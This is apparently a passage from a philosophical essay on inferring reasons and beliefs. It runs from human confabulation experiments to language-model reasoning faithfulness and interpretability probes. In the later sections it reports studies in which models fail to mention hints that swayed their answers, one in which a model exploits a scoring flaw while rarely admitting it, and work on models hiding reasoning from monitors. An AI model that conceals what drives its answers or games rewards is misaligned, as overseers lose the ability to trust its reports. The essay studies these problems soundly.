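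They conclude that theories of human behaviour should start from psychology, not neurons. The evidence from the worm supports this as advice about where to begin, but the size of the human brain is a weaker argument for it. A litre of oxygen contains, as they note, about 2 × 10²² molecules, and physicists can predict its behaviour from its pressure, volume and temperature. Levy and colleagues could reconstruct much of what people typed although nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain. They didn't need to understand how the brain produces sentences, because they had a record of every key people pressed and could train a network on those examples.

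### Which states are easiest to infer

Rules for inferring mental states from outward signs or brain signals have worked best for states closely tied to something researchers can record independently. For example, researchers can weigh what a person lifts, play her a known word or log her keystrokes, and then check their inferences against thousands of known cases. They can therefore infer fairly well what people can tell apart, which words they are hearing and which movements they are making, at least with cooperative volunteers in a laboratory.

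Emotions such as anger are harder to infer, because they lead to different behaviour in different situations, and scowls and brain activity have many other causes. A scowl can still be good evidence of anger if we know the person and have just seen someone insult him. General rules that leave out the situation have been much less reliable.

Beliefs and desires are even harder to detect, because no single movement or expression goes with expecting rain. To make the task easier, researchers could pay volunteers to bet on the weather, and might train a decoder to predict the bets from brain activity. But the pattern it relied on might mean something else when the same people were hurrying to catch a train, as AIA's activity does when the worm smells food. Researchers who train probes to read beliefs from a neural network's activity must rule out the same possibility. To test the decoder outside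 the laboratory, researchers would need to know what people expected when they weren't betting, and usually they could find out only by asking.

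## When the reasons given are not the reasons that operated

Asking people is often the best way to find out what they expect, but a riskier way to find out why they did something. As Davidson pointed out, a woman can have a good reason for taking her umbrella that plays no part in her taking it, and she may give that reason when asked. Psychologists have since produced many such cases in experiments. These cases are the strongest empirical objection to interpreting people by their reasons, because an interpreter relies on how well a reason fits an action.

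Three things can come apart in these cases:

- The stated reason is the one the agent gives when someone asks her.
- The attributed reason is the one an interpreter thinks she had.
- The operative factor is whatever made the difference to what she did. It may be one of her reasons, or it may be something like the umbrella's position in the hall, which gave her no reason to take it.

### Stockings and detergents

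*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment, in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer suggested that position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

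In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples from various categories. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

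Some of these students may have been right. If 20 out of 100 students gave the expected answer after learning the word pair, about 10 of them would have given it anyway. Even for the others, the word pair may have worked only because their mothers used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the factors they studied might have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, so people could be right that something else mattered more. This defence is weaker for the stockings, since no pair was better than another.

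Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their behaviour, they judge what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application and rate the applicant. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women then estimated how much each detail had influenced their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, their estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. For ratings of likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14. Other women, who read only a summary of each detail, predicted the effects about as accurately for each rating as the women who had read the application.

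*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that people may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had admitted that shoppers might deny the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings case tests whether people know what caused their decision, which is different from introspecting the decision itself. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs, hesitated and settled on the last one. This defends introspection, but it does not show that the stated reason is correct. A shopper who says she chose a pair "because of the weave" is making a claim about why she chose it, and that claim was wrong or at least incomplete.

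The best evidence that people do know their reasons is from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

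Many participants had considered only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowered the correlations only slightly. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, did worse than the participants. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people have no advantage over observers.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, every influence measured was a listed feature that anyone might care about, and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when an influence was noticeable and plausible, although they thought onlookers would be just as accurate. Position on a table is neither noticeable nor plausible as an influence. People can therefore be good at judging how much the reasons they considered affected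 their choice, yet miss an influence they would never have thought of as a reason.

### Swapped photographs

The stockings experiment showed that position influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify false explanations in individual cases. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

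People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 per cent. Even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. One person who had chosen a blonde woman explained that he liked her dark hair, which could not have been why he chose her. Others mentioned something true only of the face they had originally picked, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn one. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

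*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* replicated the low rate of immediate detection in a computerised version in Singapore, where participants reported 16.9 per cent of 160 swaps at the time. When the experimenters later asked whether there had been any problems, many more people mentioned the swaps, bringing the number who had reported at least one to 24 of the 32 participants.

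People may notice the swaps but not mention them. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 participants, some judging colour photographs and others judging faces. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that some of their choices had been swapped and asked which ones. They estimated that participants had noticed 65.5 per cent of the unreported swaps. Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, whether or not they reported the swap. Some had thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

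That estimate depends heavily on the colour photographs, which are easier to remember. With faces, which the original experiment used, people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported, and they may have guessed some of those. Wider pupils show that some process in the person registered the mismatch, but they are weaker evidence that the person was aware of it. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks performed face to face.

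Even if they are right, their results do little to restore trust in stated reasons. Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap at the time, and eight of them later said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. These eight knew what they had chosen, yet explained a choice they had not made. The experiment may show less about self-knowledge than Johansson and colleagues thought, but it still shows that a fluent explanation can be false.

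### Explanations after split-brain surgery

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In these split-brain patients, the left half usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand. Each half mainly receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment with one such patient. The experimenter showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another case, from *A little history goes a long way*, researchers showed the words "stand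 up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up and explained that he needed to stretch. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means making up an explanation without realising it.

These vivid demonstrations with individual patients don't tell us how often confabulation happens. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that the field relies on a small group of patients, who had different operations and perform differently. Later tests also found more communication between the hemispheres than the classic account allows. Patients could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, even when they could not compare shapes on opposite sides. When earlier patients said they had seen nothing, they may have meant that they could not name what they had seen. We therefore can't assume that the man's left hemisphere had no information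 about the snow, although his explanation left it out.

According to de Haan and colleagues, there is not enough evidence to decide whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two. If there is one, the man gave a false reason for his own action. If there are two, the one that spoke was guessing why the other had chosen the shovel, so the chicken shed was a reason it attributed to the other mind rather than one it stated for its own action.

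### Testing an attributed reason

These experiments all cast the most doubt on the reasons people give for their own behaviour. We ordinarily give a person's own explanation special authority, but the shoppers and the people with swapped photographs did not deserve it. An interpreter's explanation is a hypothesis without that authority, and she can give it up when she learns more. For example, an interpreter who knew that the stockings were identical would not suppose that people had chosen the right-hand pair for its quality.

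But the reasons that observers attribute to people can also be wrong. The observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment made the same mistakes as the people they were judging, because they too went by what seemed plausible. Interpreters who look only for reasons that would make sense of an action are likely to miss anything else that influenced it.

They can do better by changing one factor and keeping the others the same. Suppose that we think women take umbrellas because they expect rain, but suspect that some are only returning umbrellas to a neighbour. We could divide a large number of women at random into four groups, giving them different forecasts and either their own umbrellas or borrowed ones. The percentages who take the umbrella might be as follows:

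| | Own umbrella | Borrowed umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 80 | 90 |
| Forecast of a dry day | 10 | 85 |

Among women with their own umbrellas, the forecast raises the share who take them by 70 percentage points, which is good evidence that expecting rain is usually the reason. Among women with borrowed umbrellas, the forecast changes the share by only 5 points, but rain may still be the reason for many of them, even though they would otherwise have taken the umbrella to return it. To find out what difference a reason can make, we have to remove the other reasons that might take its place.

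The table also describes groups, but we may want to know about one woman. Morris and colleagues addressed this by giving each person a hundred choices in which the features varied. That works for choices between imaginary homes, but not for real decisions that a person can't repeat a hundred times, such as whether to get married.

A factor can pass this test without being a reason. If we moved the best-liked stockings from right to left and people then preferred the new right-hand pair, we would know that position affected their choice, but we would not have found anything that counted in favour of that pair. Before accepting an attributed reason, we need to know both that it made a difference and that it made the action sensible from the agent's point of view. The shoppers did have reasons for pointing at a pair of stockings, since someone had asked them to and they wanted to help. Only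 their choice of the right-hand pair needs another explanation.

### Mental causes that are not reasons

Davidson came to think that this difference between causing something and being a reason for it was central to explaining irrationality. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), he took an example from Freud. A man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he begins to worry that the branch is sticking out of the hedge and might hurt someone. He gets off, walks back to the park and returns the branch to the path.

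The man had a reason for throwing the branch away and a reason for going back, so his behaviour is not yet irrational in Davidson's sense, however odd it looks. But suppose he also judged that, all things considered, going back was not worth the time and trouble, and he accepted the principle that one should do what one judges best. His worry about the branch was a reason to go back. It also caused him to set that principle aside, though it was not a reason to do so. Davidson held that in every case of this kind, including the simpler case of wishful thinking, a mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

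This seems to threaten Davidson's own account of the mind, on which attitudes have to fit together reasonably. He replied that a mind can be divided into parts that are each fairly coherent, and that a state in one part can affect another part without giving it a reason. Something similar happens between two people, where it is easier to understand. If I grow a beautiful flower to tempt you into my garden, my wish causes you to want to see the flower, but my wish is not your reason for coming in. On Davidson's account, we draw a boundary within a person's mind where one state causes another without being a reason for it. He did not think that we could find these boundaries by introspection, or that the parts had to be little people.

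The division therefore describes irrationality better than it explains it. It does not help us predict when someone's worry will override her judgement. It is useful because it shows how an interpreter can accept that someone's reason has failed and still use reasons to understand her. We can recognise the man's lapse only because we understand his concern for other walkers, his belief about the hedge and his judgement that the trip was not worthwhile.

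A shopper who prefers the last pair she looked at, without knowing that this is why, has a preference with a cause that is not a reason. But she isn't irrational in the way the man in the park is, because she hasn't gone against any judgement or principle of her own, and she goes wrong only in explaining her choice.

### What language models write before they answer

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before giving an answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to build systems that log an AI system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. The written reasoning might already provide such a log if it includes what actually produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

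The test is easier to run on a model than on a person, because researchers can ask the same model a question twice, with one detail changed, without the first attempt affecting the second. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to answer (A) to new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Biases like this one lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task.

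*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models that, unlike those earlier ones, had been trained to reason at length. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A). When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

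Newer results are better, though very uneven. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 models, whose reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 answers that it had influenced. Some of the rates were:

| Model | Influenced answers that acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 |
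| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 |

These figures depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. For the table, another language model read the reasoning and made that judgement. A second method raised the rate for GPT-OSS-120B to 94.7 per cent and lowered the rate for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think to 71.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was also almost twice as high as in the 2025 test. We should therefore be cautious about comparing rates between studies or treating any of them as a measure of a model's general honesty. But even the best model in the table failed to mention the hint in about a tenth of the answers that the hint had influenced.

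Reasoning that omits a hint can still be accurate in other respects. As with the students who named Tide, the hint might decide between answers while the model's other considerations also influence the choice. But someone who relied on the written reasoning would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires can often show whether an automated decision is justified, even if it is not faithful to how the network computes. However, he requires the explanation to track the system's behaviour, and reasoning that leaves out a decisive hint fails to do so.

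### Reasoning that a model needs

The shoppers explained their choice after making it, so their explanation could not have helped to produce it. A model writes its reasoning before the final answer, and each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Its reasoning can therefore help to produce the answer. But if the model was already likely to give that answer, the reasoning may make no difference.

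Researchers can check this by altering a model's written reasoning and seeing whether its answer changes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. If a model gives the same answer whatever its reasoning contains, we have little ground for treating that reasoning as an account of how the model reached the answer.

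Written reasoning should be better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to get there. Suppose a model can multiply two long numbers only by writing down the intermediate results. If it gets the answer right, it probably used those results, and changing one should change the answer. In 2025 the research organisation METR applied this idea to hints. It made some hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them, and the written reasoning then almost always showed that the model was using the hint. The same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor when a task required them to reason in writing.

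One limit to this is that a model might need to write something without needing those particular words. Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small networks with special training could use a row of meaningless dots to solve problems that they could not solve by answering immediately. The dots gave the networks room to calculate, but a reader would have learned nothing from them. Corrupting the text, as Lanham and colleagues did, can help detect such cases, because the changes would make little difference to the answer. Another limit is that more capable models can do more without writing anything down, so a later model may not need to write out reasoning that an earlier one did.

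When a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning is also better evidence of how it reached the answer than of why it aimed at that answer. To use a complicated hint, a model may have to write out every step of the calculation, but it need not explain why it is relying on the hint instead of solving the problem. It can use a simple hint, such as a professor's opinion, without writing out any steps. Many of the influences we would most like to know about, such as a wish to please the user or a prejudice about an applicant, are probably just as easy for a model to act on without mentioning them.

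## Inferring a machine's beliefs and goals from its internal workings

If a model can act on a prejudice without mentioning it in its written reasoning, an investigator might hope to find the prejudice by looking inside the model. In *The Material Mind* (1973), Davidson considered how much anyone could learn this way, long before a suitable machine existed.

### An artificial man

Davidson imagined scientists who understand the human brain completely in physical terms and build a man, Art, from a few dollars' worth of water and other easily obtained materials. Art is physically just like a person. He jumps when pricked with a pin, answers questions and moves about as people do. His makers can predict all his movements and explain them by physics.

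Davidson argued that Art's makers would still have learned very little psychology. They know how the pin made Art jump, but to say that he was surprised, or that he believes Beethoven died in Vienna, they have to watch what he does and interpret it, as they would with anyone else. They may have built him with the kind of circuits that engineers use to process information, but a computer's states are information for us because we use the computer as an extension of our own faculties. Whether Art's states are information for him depends on whether he sees things as we do and means by his words what we would mean. The makers can find that out only by testing these assumptions against his behaviour as a whole.

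Suppose Art's makers discover exactly which sights and sounds lead him to say "That's a whale". They do not yet know what he means. Whether he would still say it after learning that the animal was not a mammal depends on what he means by "mammal". He might say it even if the whale looked tiny, because he believed he was looking through the wrong end of a telescope. The makers therefore cannot match a fixed part of Art's brain with the word "whale" and ignore everything else he thinks.

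Davidson considered inner facts relevant. If we opened Art up and found that somebody else was controlling his movements by radio, we would stop attributing thoughts to him. As in *Mental Events*, Davidson denied only that strict laws lead from physical descriptions to thoughts, and he compared this with a result in logic. A consistent language may be able to describe each of its own true sentences individually, but no expression in it, however complicated, applies to all of them and to nothing else.

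Suppes thought the essay should be required reading but noted that Davidson's arguments were incomplete. The claim about minds rests on a comparison with a proven result in logic and has no proof of its own. The whale example is better evidence, but it shows only that the makers cannot interpret Art's states one at a time. They might still succeed if they considered all his states together and had a good theory of which physical facts make something a belief.

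### From activity to attitudes

Chalmers wants to develop theories of this kind and apply them to AI systems, a project he calls propositional interpretability. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains what a neural network does by examining its internal components and activity. Lewis's radical interpreter started from all the physical facts about Karl, whereas Chalmers starts from the computational facts about a network, such as its inputs, outputs, activity and weights (the strengths of its connections). Researchers can record all of these and run the network again under different conditions, which gives them an advantage over anyone who studies a brain.

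Much existing research finds concepts rather than attitudes such as beliefs and goals. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred when text or pictures concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Chalmers points out that a list of active concepts would not tell us what a system thinks. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the proposition is not enough, because a system that believes a group of people is often refused loans is very different from one whose goal is for that group to be refused loans often.

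This is why Chalmers wants a log of attitudes, which he calls a "thought log". His example for a chess program goes roughly like this:

- Goal: to win the game.
- Judgement, with probability 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.
- Action: moving the queen to f8.

A complete log might never end, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers would therefore settle for the attitudes that are active or most important. A fuller log would also show which attitudes led to which others, and so give the system's reasons. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows for "generalized" attitudes, which a system can have whether or not it has a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70 in this sense.

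To compile a log, researchers need principles that connect internal states with what they represent. Chalmers finds two in most philosophical theories of mental content. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those in which an animal evolved. For example, some cells in the visual system represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it causes. If strengthening a state makes a system seek out cats, that is some evidence that the state represents cats. Philosophers widely believe that neither principle is enough by itself. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open.

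Each principle has a matching technique. Researchers test for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property off a network's internal activity. They test for use with an intervention, in which they change the activity and see what the network then does differently. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used interventions to find where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the activity for the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and then restored it piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. When they changed the layer that seemed most important, the model said that the tower was in Rome and began advising people who wanted to see it to fly there. But the change was patchy. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower",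 although we would expect someone who had really changed their mind to do so.

### The Othello network

The best-known case of combining the two techniques involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves until it could predict legal next moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, so it might have learned only which moves tend to follow which.

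Li and colleagues trained probes to identify what was on each square from the network's activity, and the probes were highly accurate. That satisfies the information principle, but a probe can pick up a correlation that plays no part in what the network does, like the one between transistors and screen brightness in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor. So Li and colleagues also changed the activity that indicated a black disc on a certain square to activity that indicated a white one. The network's predicted moves became more appropriate to a board with a white disc there, so the activity affects the network's predictions as well as carrying information about the board.

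Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a simpler kind of probe works well if it tests whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the disc is black or white. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both sides, and the same disc helps one player and hinders the other. But it also shows that a probe can test only for the categories researchers choose, and that an unsuitable choice can lead them to miss information the network contains.

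In 2024 other researchers examined how the network works out the board. They found signs of many narrow rules, each covering a particular move and a few occupied squares, rather than one general procedure for turning discs over. This is a reason to doubt that the network has grasped the rules of Othello as a person would. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the network keeps track of the board, since someone can work out a position correctly using many shortcuts.

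We have much less evidence about the network's goals. It learned to predict legal moves, not good ones, so we have no reason to write "Goal: to win" in its log. Even if a network did play to win, its goals would be harder to probe. Researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe. They can work out the state of the board by replaying the moves, but they have no independent record of what a network was aiming at. Chalmers accepts that probing applies to states like belief and does not obviously extend to goals.

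### Looking for a truth direction

The Othello network deals only with a board, but a language model can discuss almost anything. Researchers have therefore looked for an internal sign of whether a model treats a statement as true, whatever its subject. They could use such a sign to record which statements in a list the model believes.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it has a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word, and we can think of this list as a point in a space with many dimensions. A truth direction is a direction in that space along which true statements lie further than false ones. Researchers usually look at the numbers for the last item in a statement, such as the full stop. If *h* is this list of numbers, adjusted by subtracting the average over all the examples, and *w* is the direction the probe has learned, then the probe estimates the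 probability that the statement is true as:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*w*·*h*))

To calculate *w*·*h*, we multiply each number in one list by the matching number in the other and add the results. A statement that lies further along the direction has a larger sum and a probability closer to 1.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. A classifier trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" may detect only whether the city and the country belong together. It would then label those sentences correctly but misjudge "Paris is not in Australia", which is true although the two don't belong together.

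Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported truth directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures, and used interventions to make models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation by supposing that there are two directions. One, *G*, indicates truth in any sentence. The other, *N*, indicates truth in affirmative sentences and falsehood in negated ones. Compared with a false statement, a true one is therefore shifted by an amount proportional to:

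- *G* + *N*, if the sentence is affirmative
- *G* − *N*, if it is negated

A simple probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the direction *G* + *N*. How well it separates true from false negated sentences then depends on:

(*G* + *N*)·(*G* − *N*) = |*G*|² − |*N*|²

If *G* is longer than *N*, the probe ranks negated sentences correctly. If they are equally long, it doesn't separate true negated sentences from false ones, and if *N* is longer, it ranks them backwards. Researchers can solve the problem by training on both affirmative and negated sentences and keeping only *G*.

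This account helps to explain a result in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), which reports on probes trained at every layer of four models. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, *N* accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and *G* for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two were about equal. In the middle layers *G* accounted for more than *N*, and the probes ranked negated statements correctly. The pair of directions therefore seems to belong to one stage of the model's processing, and whether a probe detects truth depends on the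 layer at which it is trained.

Poulis and colleagues found other limits. They scored probes by the chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on statements that counted the cities in lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. When they put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth direction in the early and middle layers was almost at right angles to the original one. The largest model they tested had about 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so larger models may differ.

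Other recent results are more favourable. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes carried over well between most kinds of truth, including definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed on some kinds of lying, such as telling users what they want to hear, but probes trained on all the kinds together did well. The paper concludes that both general and specialised truth directions exist.

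*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether Marks and Tegmark's probes were only responding to wording, by comparing them with a classifier given only the words. When researchers trained both on comparisons of size and tested them on translations from Spanish, the classifier scored 0.49, which is about chance, and the probes scored 0.97. But when they trained the probes on "larger than" alone and tested them on "smaller than", the scores were 0.07 in a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 in one with 70 billion. Wording cannot explain the success with Spanish, but the probe trained on the smaller model did not detect truth in general.

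Researchers already use truth directions as instruments. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger's general direction once, in Qwen3-32B, and applied it to 15 versions of the model that had been trained further. In the median version, it had a 96 per cent chance of ranking a true statement above a false one. But with a threshold that accepted only 1 per cent of false statements, it typically recognised just half of the true ones, so a thought log that relied on it would have many gaps.

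All these tests also check the probe's output against the facts, whereas a thought log should record what the model believes. If a model wrongly placed a city in Germany, a probe that detected this belief would be marked wrong. The difference hardly matters for well-known facts about Paris, but it matters a great deal for the questions on which we most want to know what a model believes, because the model may disagree with us about them.

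### Information that the answers do not reflect

Even a probe that is always right shows only that the information is present. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with models' own answers about whether negated statements, such as a claim that a city is not in a certain country, were true. He tested models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. His score, *d*′, measures how well a probe or a model's answers separate true statements from false ones. A score of 0 means no separation, a negative score means that false statements are ranked above true ones, and the highest possible score here was 4.54.

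| Model | Probe, before training as an assistant | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Before this training, probes perfectly separated true statements from false ones in all four models, yet Apertus's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones. A probe trained on affirmative statements made the same mistake in Apertus. This suggests that the model's answers depended on whether the city and country belonged together, though Laubrock did not check this for individual statements.

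He then used interventions to find out what the training had changed. At layer 16 of the original Apertus, he replaced the activity for the few words after each statement with activity from a version that had received part of the additional training. This repaired the answers completely, while replacing the activity for the statement itself at that layer made no difference. But in OLMo 2, replacing the activity for the statement at layer 12 produced 82 per cent of the improvement. Training had improved both models' answers, but in OLMo 2 it had also changed how the model represented the statement.

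The principle of information implies that the original Apertus represented that Paris is not in Australia, but the principle of use implies that it did not, at least as far as its answers went. A log compiled from probes would include a judgement that had no effect on what the model said, while a log compiled from its answers would omit information that the model soon used after further training. Further training does not always help. When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, probes again did well, but the additional training made the models' answers worse on average.

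Davidson thought that taking Art apart would save his makers only some experiments, because it would tell them what he would do in fully specified circumstances. Laubrock's work shows that looking inside a machine can be more useful than that, because we could not have told from Apertus's answers alone whether it lacked the information or failed to use it.

### Believing and accepting

An internal state that carries information and affects the answers may still not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, examine a common way of arguing that such a state is one. Researchers list the typical features of beliefs, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that it is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four such features: the states should usually be accurate, fit together coherently, occur across many subjects,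 and help produce the system's behaviour.

Friedman and Duede reply that a state could meet these conditions without being a belief. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to take it for granted when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. Someone planning an outdoor wedding might believe that it will probably stay dry but accept that it will rain and hire a marquee, because a downpour would ruin the day. If she had to bet on the weather, she would still bet on a dry day. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what we accept varies with what is at stake.

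A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, because nothing is at stake in any of the sentences. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to vary the stakes and the evidence independently. Friedman and Duede think that designing suitable examples for a probe would be a research task in itself. They add that a system might have different beliefs in different contexts, as some philosophers think people do, and that studying it in only one context would not reveal this.

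Another worry is that probes reflect the researchers' own categories, as when people looked for black and white discs in the Othello network. Most true statements are also reasonable and widely believed by experts, so a "truth" probe might be detecting one of those properties instead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal activity that carries it, from its content, what it represents. A probe may find the vehicle without establishing the content. Researchers can test a probe on popular misconceptions to see whether it detects truth or common opinion. Distinguishing truth from expert opinion is harder, because researchers rely on experts to say which statements are true.

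Friedman and Duede extend the argument to goals. On one account of desire that philosophers have applied to language models, a system desires something if it has enough features from a list that includes doing what it believes will bring the thing about, taking pleasure in it, and paying attention to news that bears on it. Researchers could look for signs of these features inside a model, or they could give it choices and see what it does. Friedman and Duede suspect that even perfect access to a model's workings may be neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it has desires.

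The philosopher Iwan Williams has studied intentions in a similar way, using research into how a language model writes rhyming couplets. The model settles on a likely last word before it writes the line, but a rival word still influences the line. Williams takes this as evidence that the model doesn't have an ordinary intention, which would involve more commitment. Friedman and Duede answer that people often keep a second plan in reserve. Someone who intends to have a picnic may choose a park near a café in case of rain, and she still intends to have the picnic. To decide whether the model does anything similar, we would need to know much more about how it behaves when its plans go wrong.

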